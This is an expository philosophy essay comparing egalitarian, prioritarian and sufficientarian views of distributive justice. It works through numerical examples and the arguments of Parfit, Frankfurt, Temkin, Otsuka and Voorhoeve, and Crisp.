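# Unequal Shares or Too Little: Whether Distributive Justice Concerns Equality, Priority or Having Enough

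## Total, level and gap: what the views disagree about

Distributive justice is the branch of philosophy that asks how benefits and burdens ought to fall among people. The modern debate dates largely from 1971, when the American philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. Utilitarianism had been the leading theory for more than a century before that. It holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), utilitarians prefer a society in which Anna has 1 and Bob has 100 to one in which each has 20, because 101 is more than 40. Rawls thought that adding up well-being in this way neglects the fact that each person has a separate life to lead.

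Many philosophers since Rawls have agreed that how benefits are divided matters as well as their total, but they disagree about which feature of the division matters. Egalitarians hold that it is bad or unjust in itself for some to be worse off than others. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, and they place no value on equality as such. Sufficientarians hold that what matters, or matters most, is that people have enough. Harry Frankfurt gave the sufficientarian view its best-known statement in a 1987 article, and Derek Parfit separated the prioritarian view from the egalitarian one in a 1991 lecture.

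These positions are easy to confuse because the most shocking cases violate all of them. *Symposium on Liam Shields' Just Enough* (Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme, 2017) begins with a world in which some people starve while others take champagne showers. Most people would call that world unjust, but the example can't settle whether it is unjust because some have too little or because they have so much less than others, since both are true.

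### Three things to measure

The total is how much there is altogether. A person's level is how much that person has, whatever others have. A gap is how far apart two people's levels are. These can change separately. If everyone gets five more units, the total and every level rise but the gaps stay the same. Moving a unit from one person to another changes two levels and several gaps but not the total.

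Writers use the word "absolute" for both the total and the level. An "absolute shortage" of grain usually means that the total is too small. "Absolute poverty" means that a person's level is below some fixed line, and it can be widespread in a country with plenty of grain. Parfit used "absolute" for the level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) quotes a passage in which he compares badly off people to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The words "total" and "level" avoid this ambiguity.

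Suppose there are n people, and each has enough at or above a threshold s. If the total is less than n × s, no division can give everyone enough, and there is a shortage. If the total is n × s or more, an equal split would give everyone enough. If some people are still below the threshold, the problem is how the total is divided, which is misallocation.

The test assumes that everyone has the same threshold; where needs differ, the total must reach the sum of the individual thresholds. It also assumes that goods can be transferred without loss and that people produce as much after a redistribution as before. Real transfers have administrative costs and may weaken the incentive to work. These losses matter more when the total is close to the amount needed. With a threshold of 10, four people at 9, 9, 11 and 11 have exactly the 40 units they need between them, so any loss in redistribution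 would make it impossible for all four to have enough.

Whether there is a shortage also depends on who is counted in n. A village of four people with 7 units each has 28 units and needs 40, which is a shortage. If we include a neighbouring village where four people have 30 units each, the eight people have 148 units and need 80. The first village is just as hungry, but the problem is now misallocation. Philosophers disagree about whom to count. Parfit (1995) remarks in *Equality or Priority?* that if inequality is bad in itself, the natural scope is everyone who ever lives, while those who base justice on co-operation may include only the people who contribute to the common product. This restriction has large consequences because the widest inequalities are global.

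### Four people and a threshold of ten

The table sets out three situations for four people, each with a threshold of 10.

| What the four people have | Total (40 needed) | Lowest level | Number below 10 | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 7, 7) | 28 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 6, 20, 30) | 60 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| (12, 15, 40, 93) | 160 | 12 | 0 | 81 |

In (7, 7, 7, 7) there is a shortage. In (4, 6, 20, 30) there is misallocation. The two poorer people fall short of enough by 10 units in total, and the two richer people have 30 more than they need, so two thirds of the surplus could be lost in transfer and the rest would still cover the shortfall. In (12, 15, 40, 93) everyone has enough, though very unequally. The gap between richest and poorest is larger there than in (4, 6, 20, 30), whether measured as a difference or as a ratio (7.75 against 7.5), yet the worst-off person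 has three times as much.

The comparison rests on two stipulations from Parfit. First, each unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, so a rise from 99 to 100 does a person as much good as a rise from 9 to 10. Second, nobody in the example deserves more than anyone else or has a prior claim to what they hold. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, would reject the second stipulation as a way of approaching justice, because he thinks we can't judge who holds what without knowing how they came by it. Parfit's answer is that in some cases nobody does deserve more or have a prior claim, which is enough to give the subject a start.

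Egalitarians object to the inequality in (4, 6, 20, 30) and (12, 15, 40, 93). They have no such objection to (7, 7, 7, 7), where everyone has the same. But most egalitarians are what Parfit calls pluralists, who also think it better in itself when people are better off, so they can still regret that everyone has only 7. They can even judge (12, 15, 40, 93) the best of the three overall while holding that it is the worst in terms of equality.

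It also matters whether an egalitarian calls a gap bad or unjust. Suppose the figures measure health, and no treatment could move any of it from the person at 30 to the person at 4. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad as a state of affairs will still regret the gap, but those who think it unjust, and tie injustice to wrongdoing, have nothing to object to, because nobody could have done otherwise.

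Prioritarians set no threshold at 10 and do not object to gaps as such. They would move a unit from the person at 30 to the person at 4, because it matters more at 4. They would also move one from 93 to 12, although a unit matters less to them at 12 than at 4. They think (7, 7, 7, 7) is the best way to divide 28 among four people, and regret only how low everyone is. In these examples, prioritarians and egalitarians recommend the same transfers for different reasons. Their disagreement shows when a gap closes without benefiting anyone, the case behind Parfit's best-known objection to egalitarianism.

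Sufficientarians object to (7, 7, 7, 7) and to (4, 6, 20, 30), but Frankfurt would not have objected to (12, 15, 40, 93). In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) takes the core of the view to be that benefits below the threshold have priority over benefits above it, for reasons that do not derive from some other goal. The literature usually divides sufficientarianism into a positive thesis, that it is morally valuable for people to have enough, and a negative thesis, that no further distributive principle applies once they do.

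Not every sufficientarian accepts the negative thesis. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) argues that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once they have enough, the reasons for benefiting them change but need not disappear. A sufficientarian of this kind could still prefer a narrower spread than (12, 15, 40, 93), though with less urgency or on other grounds.

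Sufficientarians also disagree about what to do when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose there are 28 units for four people and the threshold is 10. Sufficientarians who judge by headcount want as many people as possible to have enough, so they prefer (10, 10, 4, 4), where two people reach the threshold, to (7, 7, 7, 7), where no one does. Those who add up how far people fall below the threshold get a total shortfall of 12 either way, so they have no reason to prefer either distribution.

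Utilitarians rank the three distributions by their totals, 160 above 60 above 28, and don't object to how any of them is divided. On Parfit's stipulation, moving a unit from someone at 30 to someone at 4 leaves the total unchanged, so utilitarians are indifferent to a transfer that everyone else favors.

Egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians all condemn (4, 6, 20, 30), as they do the champagne showers, so neither case helps much in choosing between their views. More useful are cases where people are equal but have too little, or where everyone has plenty but the gap is wide. Real disputes are seldom so clear, and a sufficientarian can often argue that a complaint about a gap is really a complaint about a level. *Health sufficientarianism and health inequality* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that the reason for concern about social differences in health is the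 underlying risk of absolute deficiency. An egalitarian can test this claim by asking whether the concern remains when everyone in the comparison is healthy.

### What the numbers are numbers of

So far the units have been units of benefit. If they are units of money instead, some of the verdicts change. The same sum usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so a transfer from someone with 30 to someone with 4 now raises total well-being, and utilitarians join the others in recommending it. They would withdraw their support if the transfer discouraged so much work that total well-being fell overall.

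Money is also a poor guide to how people's lives are going. Suppose that the person with 12 in (12, 15, 40, 93) has an illness and must spend 5 on medicine. That leaves 7 for everything a healthy person buys with 10, so not everyone has enough after all. Likewise, the people in (7, 7, 7, 7) have equal money but may be very unequal in other ways. Rawls proposed a broader measure, which he called primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect, which are useful whatever one wants from life. But two people with the same primary goods can still be very differently placed if one uses a wheelchair and the buildings in town have only stairs. That is why the economist Amartya Sen suggested looking at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be, from eating adequately to appearing in public without shame.

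Well-being is what the goods are for, but the main problem with measuring it directly is that people's wants adapt. Someone who has learned to expect little may be satisfied on an income of 4, while someone brought up on oysters and fine wine may be miserable on 20. An egalitarian about satisfaction would have to send money from the first person to the second, which strikes most philosophers as perverse. The shortage test is also hard to apply to well-being, because nobody can transfer a unit of it from one person to another. The test has to be applied to the resources each person needs to reach the chosen level.

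Whether people chose their position also matters to many egalitarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) quotes Larry Temkin's claim that it is unjust for some to be worse off than others "through no fault of their own". Egalitarians who accept this often want to equalise opportunities rather than outcomes. They see no injustice if one landowner plants apple trees, another digs a swimming pool, and only the apple grower ends up with an income, but they do see injustice if blight ruins one of two orchards.

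Other people's holdings can matter even to someone who cares only about whether people have enough. Bucelli (2017), in *Inequality, poverty and the grounds of our normative concerns*, points out that what is enough to take part in social life varies with the society. A person whose income stays the same while everyone else's rises may therefore drop below the threshold. The gap matters here only because it has raised the threshold, so a sufficientarian can accept this without becoming an egalitarian.

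Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, think that shares are secondary. They want a society without domination or inferior status, and they care about distributions to the extent that these produce such relations. Their view doesn't fit either side of the argument over gaps and levels, since a relational egalitarian can find (12, 15, 40, 93) harmless if the person with 93 has no power over the person with 12.

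### What is wrong, and why it happened

The distribution (4, 6, 20, 30) raises two questions that are easily confused. The moral question is what is bad about it, and the factual question is why two people have less than enough when there is enough for everyone. Bucelli's survey of the reasons for caring about poverty and inequality shows how the answers connect. People who oppose inequality because it slows growth or weakens democracy should drop that objection if there is good evidence that it does neither, but such evidence does not affect the objection that inequality is unjust in itself. Bucelli also explains how a sufficientarian can come to care about gaps, by combining the moral claim that everyone should have enough with the factual claim that wide gaps keep some people from having it. If the factual claim is refuted, the sufficientarian loses this reason to care about gaps but can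 still hold the moral claim.

Causes can still make a moral difference, and philosophers disagree about how much. Peter Singer holds that the duty to relieve suffering does not depend on how it arose. Thomas Pogge argues that severe poverty today, unlike that of the early American settlers, persists because of how people have organised the world economy, not because of soil or climate. On his account, those who uphold that economic order are doing harm, which is worse than failing to help. Critics reply, as Bucelli notes, that this makes the moral case depend on causal claims that are hard to establish. The same problem arises within a single society when people starve on its streets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the society's justice depends partly on whether it tolerates the starvation as a side effect, defends it as necessary, or has tried to prevent it and fallen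 short.

Each question has its own kinds of evidence. Famine records and poverty statistics can show whether there was a shortage or a misallocation, and studies of unequal societies can show how gaps affect people. None of this can show that a gap is bad when it affects no one. To assess that claim, philosophers construct cases in which only one thing varies and ask what a principle implies about them, or they work out formally which principles are consistent with one another. Surveys of what people judge fair can't settle what is just, because a majority can be wrong. But when philosophers defend a view by saying that everyone finds the alternative absurd, a survey can check that claim.

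## Imagined cases on whether inequality is bad in itself

Frankfurt thought that most people who object to inequality have misunderstood their own reaction. In his 1987 article "Equality as a Moral Ideal", he argued that when we look at people much worse off than ourselves, we are disturbed by how little they have. We notice the difference between their resources and ours at the same time, and mistakenly blame it. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, quotes a later statement of the same contrast, between "a relative quantitative discrepancy" and "an absolute qualitative deficiency". As evidence, Frankfurt offered the gap between the well-to-do and the rich, which can be enormous yet leaves most of us unmoved. If gaps as such troubled us, he reasoned, this one should too.

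Frankfurt's example of the mistake was the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who had written that equality forbids giving any citizen less than an equal share of the community's resources merely so that others can have more. To show that the United States fell short of this ideal, Dworkin pointed to the many Americans who were chronically out of work, earned less than any realistic poverty line, or had handicaps and special needs. Frankfurt replied that this is evidence of poverty. He thought Dworkin really objected to these people not making a decent living, rather than to their having smaller shares than others.

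Dworkin's evidence fits both readings, though. If everyone in the country had been as poor as these Americans, their hardship would not have been evidence that some citizens went short so that others could have more. It counted as a failure of equality because the country was rich. Frankfurt may be right about what moved Dworkin most, but the passage doesn't show that the comparison was irrelevant to Dworkin's argument.

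Frankfurt also thought that the mistake does harm. People who want an equal share have to look at what others have before they can tell whether to be content, and they need never ask what their own lives require. He called this alienating because it draws their attention away from what they care about and what would satisfy them. He thought that it distracts theorists too. Working out an equal share takes only division, while working out how much is enough takes some view of what a good life needs, and he thought theorists had neglected that harder question. An egalitarian can accept most of this, since dwelling on a principle can be bad for people even if the principle is true, as it often is for those who think constantly about their own fairness.

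Rondel also finds almost nobody in the literature who holds the view Frankfurt attacks, that everyone should have the same amount of money. He adds that egalitarians can accept Frankfurt's positive thesis and reject only the negative one. When Frankfurt reprinted the article in 2015 as the first half of a short book, *On Inequality*, he softened the negative thesis slightly. In 1987 he had written that differences in what people have would not matter morally as long as nobody had too little. In the book he calls this "of no special or deliberate concern".

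That leaves our indifference to the gap between the well-to-do and the rich, which Roger Crisp later sharpened with a case set in Beverly Hills. Frankfurt takes this indifference to show that gaps don't matter, but it has other possible explanations. Past a certain point more money may do people very little good, so that a millionaire and a billionaire have nearly equal well-being, and an egalitarian about well-being has little to object to. Or the gap may matter slightly, but we ignore it because we are focused on worse problems elsewhere. Frankfurt had a separate argument from scarcity, about medicine that would save no one if everybody got the same amount, but testing his explanation of our indifference requires cases where the other explanations don't apply. Parfit supplied some, and used them to offer egalitarians a different replacement for equality.

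### Nagel's two children

Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) begins with a case from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, the first healthy and happy and the second with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could have special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Moving to the suburb would benefit the first child substantially more than moving to the city would benefit the second. Parfit assigns figures to these outcomes, but warns that well-being cannot be measured so precisely.

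| | Healthy child | Child with the handicap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Utilitarians choose the suburb. Nagel says that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, because it is more urgent to benefit the second child even though the benefit is smaller. Parfit sees two ideas here. One is that the city leaves a gap of 10 between the children, rather than 16. The other is that the second child is badly off, which makes helping him urgent. To separate them, Parfit asks whether helping this child would be just as urgent if he had no healthier sibling. Parfit suspects that Nagel would say yes. If so, Nagel has been using the language of equality to express prioritarianism, which Parfit calls the Priority View.

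On Parfit's figures, a prioritarian who chooses the city must give a good deal of priority to the worse-off child. The healthy child has 5 units less in the city than in the suburb and the other child has 1 more, so the one unit from level 9 to 10 must count for more than the five from 20 to 25. On the Priority View as Parfit describes it, large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh small ones to the worse off, so someone could hold that view and still choose the suburb.

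Parfit thinks other writers have made the same slip as Nagel. Richard Norman, for instance, wrote that when we give extra resources to people who are ill or handicapped, the aim is that everybody should have an equally worthwhile life. Parfit points out that we could achieve that aim by making the healthy ill. Norman can't have meant this, and he would lose nothing by dropping "equally" and saying that everybody should, as far as possible, have a worthwhile life.

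The children's gap might also have bad effects, such as resentment, which would give anyone a reason to dislike it. So Parfit devised the Divided World, a case in which the gap has no effects. Half of the world's people live on one side of the Atlantic and half on the other, before anyone has crossed it, and neither half knows that the other exists. In one state, half are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. Average well-being is higher in the first, at 150, but many people think the second is better. Those who think inequality is bad in itself can explain this by saying that the gap is bad even though nobody could notice it. Prioritarians can instead say that in moving from the first state to the second, the worse off gain 45 and the better off lose 55, but the gains count for more because they go to people at a lower level. So even in this case, people can prefer equal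 shares without valuing equality.

### Levelling down

To tell equality and priority apart, we need a case where a gap closes but nobody gains. Parfit distinguishes three kinds of egalitarian by how much they care about things besides equality. Pure egalitarians care only about equality. They prefer an outcome where everyone's well-being is at 150 to one where half the people are at 199 and half at 200, and they have no reason to prefer a world where everyone flourishes equally to one where everyone is equally miserable. Strong and moderate egalitarians are pluralists, who also value well-being.

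Strong egalitarians and moderates disagree about changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Suppose that everyone is at 100, and then half of them rise to 200. Strong egalitarians think that a change like this can make the outcome worse, all things considered, because the new inequality is so bad. Moderates think that the benefits always outweigh the inequality. But they can still say that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, even though average well-being is 135, since the inequality comes partly at the expense of the people at the bottom.

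In the reverse case, half the population is at 100 and half at 200, and a natural disaster takes from the better-off half everything they have above 100. All these egalitarians believe that the earlier inequality was bad in itself, and if something is bad in itself, an outcome without it is better in that respect, however it went away. They therefore have to agree that the disaster was in one respect a change for the better, though it harmed half the population and helped no one. Pure egalitarians must call it an improvement without qualification, and strong egalitarians must call it an improvement overall whenever they think the inequality was worse than the loss. Moderates can call it a change for the worse on balance, but they still have to count the end of the inequality as a small gain, and the critic denies that it is a gain at all. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In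 a grimmer version, people destroy the eyes of the sighted without giving sight to anyone, and egalitarians must still say that the result is better in one respect.

Some moderates answer that we should judge a moral theory only by its overall verdicts, and that their verdicts match everyone else's. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse. This seems right. A theory could condemn every murder and still be a bad theory if it held that murder is wrong mainly because it upsets the neighbours.

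Egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by holding that inequality is unjust without holding that it is bad as a state of affairs. They can then say that we have reason to remove a gap only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. But on their view there is nothing to regret in the Divided World, because nobody there did anything wrong. Jensen (2003), in *What Is the Difference Between (Moderate) Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism?*, instead proposes defining egalitarianism by the value of benefits, so that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is relative to others. Levelling down benefits nobody, so nothing in this definition makes it good. The definition still relies on comparisons between people, but it leaves out the thought that the gap itself is regrettable, which is what made many people egalitarians.

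Prioritarians avoid this objection. When the better off lose what they had, prioritarians see people being harmed and no good to weigh against the harm. Parfit took this as a strong reason to look for prioritarian grounds for egalitarian conclusions, though he thought the objection was forceful but not decisive. He says it is not absurd to claim that the disaster was good in one way.

### Temkin's defence of equality

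Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He says it is unfair for some people to be blind through no fault of their own while others see, and that unfairness is bad. He doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He argues that justice, freedom and utility would also have terrible implications if we pursued any one of them alone, and nobody thinks this refutes them.

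Temkin also wants to explain why the levelling-down objection strikes people as crushing. He traces its force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one outcome can be worse than another in some way only if it is worse in some way for somebody, and likewise for better. If the Slogan is true, the levelled-down world cannot be better in any way, and egalitarianism fails. Temkin thinks people constantly rely on the Slogan without defending it, as economists do when they assume that a change that helps some people and hurts none must be an improvement. He also finds it in Robert Nozick's story of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, whose fans each willingly pay him a little extra to watch him play. Nozick asks what complaint anyone else could have, since their own shares are unchanged.

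Temkin's first argument against the Slogan uses the non-identity problem, which Parfit himself discovered. Suppose a generation must choose between having children now while using up natural resources, and waiting a few years while conserving them. If they don't wait, the parents live slightly better, but their children live much worse than the children they would have had later. Most people think not waiting is the worse choice. But children conceived years later would be different children. The children born now would never have existed if their parents had waited, so not waiting isn't worse for them. It also isn't worse for the parents, who gain by it, or for the children who would have been born later, who will never exist. The Slogan therefore implies that not waiting cannot be worse at all.

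Temkin's second argument against the Slogan uses an example about the afterlife. It applies even if a defender confines the Slogan to cases where our choices don't affect who exists. In one outcome, saints and sinners fare as well as they deserve to. In another, the saints fare no worse than in the first, and the sinners fare even better than the saints. Many people, including Aristotle and Kant on Temkin's reading, would see something bad about the second outcome, although it is worse for nobody.

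The economist and philosopher John Broome answers that it is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice and suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin asks us to imagine saints who have never heard of the sinners, or who know about them and are glad for them. He doubts that these saints' lives go worse in any real sense. He then imagines a world with only sinners, who live in undeserved bliss. If that is unjust, the injustice is surely not bad for the sinners. Broome replies that there is no injustice in this world, because desert settles only how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks that desert has an absolute part too, since we object to punishing the innocent, or punishing petty theft savagely, whatever happens to anyone else. Neither example does much to persuade someone who has no belief in desert at all, and for them the argument rests on the non-identity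 problem alone.

Most prioritarians would do well to concede Temkin's point about the Slogan, because their own view conflicts with its spirit. Temkin takes the argument from Ingmar Persson. Suppose that we can give a benefit of 5 units either to someone at 10 or to someone at 50. Prioritarians think that the outcome is better if the benefit goes to the person at 10, but there is nobody for whom it is better by the extra amount. So they too think the value of an outcome depends on more than what is good for the people in it. The two views still differ, because for a prioritarian the extra value always comes with a benefit to someone, whereas the egalitarian finds value in a change that benefits nobody.

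Parfit later replied that the objection never needed the Slogan. It may well be in some way better if wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve, or if we keep our promises, even when nobody benefits. We can grant this and still be unable to believe that a disaster that makes everyone equally badly off is good in any way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same reply with two distributions among four people, (1, 1, 5, 5) and (3, 7, 10, 15). Egalitarians are supposed to find the first better in one respect, though everyone has less, including the worst-off person. It seems perverse for a theory of distributive justice to imply that the first is better in any respect.

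The example depends on how we measure inequality. The absolute differences between people are smaller in (1, 1, 5, 5), where the top is 4 above the bottom, than in the other distribution, where it is 12 above. But the top has five times as much as the bottom in both, and (1, 1, 5, 5) has the higher Gini coefficient, which measures gaps relative to the average (0.33 against 0.28). An egalitarian who cares about proportions can therefore agree with the prioritarian that (1, 1, 5, 5) is better in no respect. Temkin can't give this reply, because he holds that inequality is worse when some have 2,000 and others 1,000 than when some have 20 and others 10. No egalitarian can give it if we replace (1, 1, 5, 5) with (1, 1, 1, 1), which is perfectly equal on any measure.

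Prioritarians who like the idea behind the Slogan can also revise it. On a wider version, which the Encyclopedia attributes to Nils Holtug among others, one outcome can be worse than another if the other would have been better for the people who would have existed in it. The hasty policy can then be worse because the patient policy would have been better for the children born under it. This version still implies that levelling down is not good in any respect. But it also requires that existing can be better for someone than never existing, and some philosophers, including Broome, deny that this makes sense.

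Temkin has his own case against prioritarians, which does not involve levelling down. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid towards an inhabited planet, at some sacrifice to themselves. In one version the planet's people are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off. Their absolute level and the good the minerals would do them are the same in both versions, so prioritarians must say that the reasons to divert the asteroid are equally strong. Temkin finds this implausible. He thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more when the planet's people are the worst off in the universe.

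Prioritarians can reply that, in the first version, we regret that the asteroid is going to people who need it less than others do, and we wish we could send it elsewhere. This explains why the two versions feel different, but not why the travellers should give up more in the second, as Temkin claims. Anyone who shares his judgment about the sacrifice therefore has some reason to be an egalitarian. But the judgment has the odd consequence that the travellers would have to find out how everyone else in the universe is doing before deciding how much to give up for people whose condition they can see clearly.

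### One person at risk, or two with competing claims

The most discussed recent objection to prioritarianism concerns risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, compare a choice made for one person with a choice between two people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Anandi is about to develop an impairment that is equally likely to be severe or slight, and she must be treated before anyone knows which it will be. One treatment works only on the severe impairment and the other only on the slight one.

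| | Anandi's level if the impairment is severe | Her level if it is slight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Anandi should, for her own sake, have the treatment for the slight impairment, which gives her more well-being on average. Prioritarians who apply their weights to people's final well-being may disagree. Suppose the moral value of a level of well-being is its square root, so that each further unit counts for less. The treatment for the severe impairment then has an expected moral value of (√4 + √7)/2, about 2.32, and the other has (√2 + √10)/2, about 2.29. Someone using this rule to choose for Anandi would give her the treatment that is worse for her in expectation, although the choice affects no one else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that prioritarians ignore a perfectly good justification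 to Anandi for the other choice, namely that it was her best bet.

The same figures can be divided between two people, with no uncertainty. Bernard will have the severe impairment, which leaves him at 4 with treatment and 2 without. Chimwala will have the slight one, which leaves her at 10 with treatment and 7 without. We can treat only one. Treating Chimwala does more good, 3 units against 2, but it would be hard to justify to Bernard, who would be worse off even with treatment than Chimwala would be without it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that we should treat him. Prioritarians agree, but for the same reason, and to the same degree, as in Anandi's case. Their scores, 4.65 for treating Bernard and 4.58 for treating Chimwala, are Anandi's scores doubled, so it makes no difference to them that one person's loss is now another person's gain.

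Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that a theory of justice should respect both what they call the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. The first makes it appropriate to balance a person's possible gains against that same person's possible losses, while the second forbids treating different people's gains and losses in that way. In a later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, they argue that egalitarian views meet this requirement more fully than prioritarian ones. An egalitarian can say that inequality arises only between people, so it gives us no reason to override Anandi's best bet but does give us a reason to treat Bernard.

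Prioritarians can respond by accepting the distinction. Andrew Williams restricts the Priority View to conflicts between people, so that Anandi's case is a matter of prudence and the worse off get extra weight only in cases like that of Bernard and Chimwala, who have claims against each other. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, objects that the strength of these claims still doesn't depend on how other people are doing. In Lange's case, parents are about to have one of two pairs of twins, each pair equally likely. Anne would have a moderate impairment and her twin Betty a very severe one. Chloe would have a moderate impairment and her twin Daisy none. If the family moves to the coast, Anne can rise from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is full health. If they move to the mountains, Chloe can have the same improvement. Nothing can be done for Betty, at 0.2, and Daisy needs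 nothing. Lange thinks that the family should move to the mountains for Chloe's sake, because she would still be worse off than her twin after treatment, while Anne is already better off than hers. Restricted prioritarians would consider the two moves equally good. The case shows clearly where the views differ, but it seems unlikely to change anyone's mind, since a reader who feels no inclination to choose the mountains has only learned that they are not an egalitarian.

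Other prioritarians stand by their verdict on Anandi. We might feel that a given benefit to a child matters more in the future where he is badly off than in the future where he is thriving. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, argues that giving priority to the worse off is itself a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He allows that prioritarianism may disregard the unity of the individual, but argues that this need not count against it as a view about distributive justice, which concerns shares between people. He concludes by tracing the whole objection to an intuition about the one-person case that he does not find decisive.

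Parfit's reply is the most ambitious, because he tries to show that the egalitarian cannot consistently treat the two cases differently. Suppose that one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is very badly off at 10 and the other very well off at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can either raise the badly-off one to 20 or raise the well-off one to 91. The second act gives each man better prospects, with an expected average of 50.5 rather than 50. Yet we know that it would leave one of them at 10 in order to give a slightly larger benefit to someone at 80. Otsuka agrees that we should help whoever is badly off.

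Parfit then removes Ted from the case. Tom is now the only person we can affect, he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, and the acts would have the same effects on him as before. If we gamble on his being at 80 and he turns out to be at 10, he can make the same complaint as when Ted was there, and we can give him the same answer, that it was his best bet. Parfit sees no reason why this answer should satisfy Tom when he is alone if it didn't when Ted was there. He adds that Tom is not really alone. If most people are at 50, then Tom at 10 is worse off than most people, and egalitarians have their own reason to help him. Otsuka and Voorhoeve don't deny this. They mean their claim about the one-person case to hold when we set aside other people's well-being.

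The argument can persuade only those who share Parfit's judgment about Tom and Ted together. Someone could instead conclude that if the gamble is right for Tom alone, it is also right for Tom and Ted. Utilitarians accept this conclusion, which means knowingly leaving one man at 10 for the sake of another at 80.

### How much the intuitions can carry

Norman doubts that we can answer such questions at all. He said that he did not know which state of the Divided World was worse, and that it is no longer clear how to judge inequality once we strip away the social setting in which people ordinarily judge it. Parfit answered that we have no trouble with other comparisons in the same imagined case. Half at 100 and half at 200 is clearly better than half at 100 and half at 50, and clearly worse than everyone at 200. But these examples show only that we can rank bare distributions when one of them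 is better for some people and worse for nobody. Norman's difficulty was with ranking them when only the gap is in question.

Some of the cases also provoke reactions to something other than the inequality. Blinding the sighted is a horrifying act, and we can easily mistake our horror at the act for a judgment that nothing about the outcome is good. The natural disaster is a fairer test, and it is noticeably less shocking. Parfit stipulates that his units measure well-being, but it is difficult to read "half at 100 and half at 200" without thinking of incomes. Readers who think of incomes will favour the poorer half because extra money does them more good, which is a utilitarian reason.

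The levelling-down dispute is also hard to settle by intuition. Everyone except pure egalitarians and some strong egalitarians agrees that the disaster made things worse overall. The remaining question is whether it made things better in one respect, and we get little practice with that question in ordinary moral life. Temkin's intuition is that it did and his critics' is that it didn't, but by then both sides have a theory to defend. Surveys can at most measure how many people agree with each side.

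Intuitions about imagined cases are more useful as evidence against general principles. Anyone who thinks the hasty generation chose badly has to give up the Slogan, at least in its simple form, whatever they think about equality. Anyone who would help the handicapped child just as urgently if he had no brother or sister can't say that inequality is their only reason for helping him. These conclusions depend on judgments that most people share, and they are more secure than any verdict on whether an inequality that affects nobody is bad.

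Philosophers continue to propose cases, some of which count against their own views. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case from Otsuka in which one outcome seems better than another, and prioritarians can explain why but egalitarians apparently can't. O'Brien disputes this apparent advantage for prioritarians.

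## Imagined cases on whether anything matters once everyone has enough

Frankfurt thought nobody minds the gap between the well-to-do and the rich, but he gave no figures and no full account of why our concern should end. Crisp (2003) supplied both in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, and argued against prioritarians as well as egalitarians.

Crisp first imagines a scale from 1 to 101, on which raising someone from level 1 to level 2 has a moral weight of 100, from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on down to a weight of 1 for the step from 100 to 101. Ten people are at 1 and 15,000 are at 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, which takes each of them to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which takes them to 99. Pain relief has a value of 3,775 for each of the ten, or 37,750 in all. A chocolate has a value of only 3, but 15,000 of them have a value of 45,000. Prioritarians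 who add up weighted benefits in this way must therefore choose the chocolates. Changing the weights doesn't help, since benefits to a large enough number of rich people will always outweigh relief for the ten.

Prioritarians can avoid this problem by giving extra beneficiaries less weight the better off they are. Crisp tests this reply with the Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine to one of two groups.

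| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| No wine | 80 | 90 |
| Wine for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Wine for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

Prioritarians who put little enough weight on how many people benefit have to give the wine to the ten Rich, which Crisp finds "somewhat absurd". He then draws the much stronger conclusion that, at this level, being worse off gives people no claim to priority at all, so if the two groups were the same size there would be no reason to favor either.

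The figures support only the weaker point. On the weights from the chocolate case, giving the wine to the Rich has a value of 410 and giving it to the Super-rich has a value of 210,000, so a prioritarian who adds up weighted benefits in the ordinary way agrees with Crisp that the Super-rich should get it. The stronger conclusion depends on our reaction when the groups are equally large, and Crisp reports his own reaction to that case without arguing for it.

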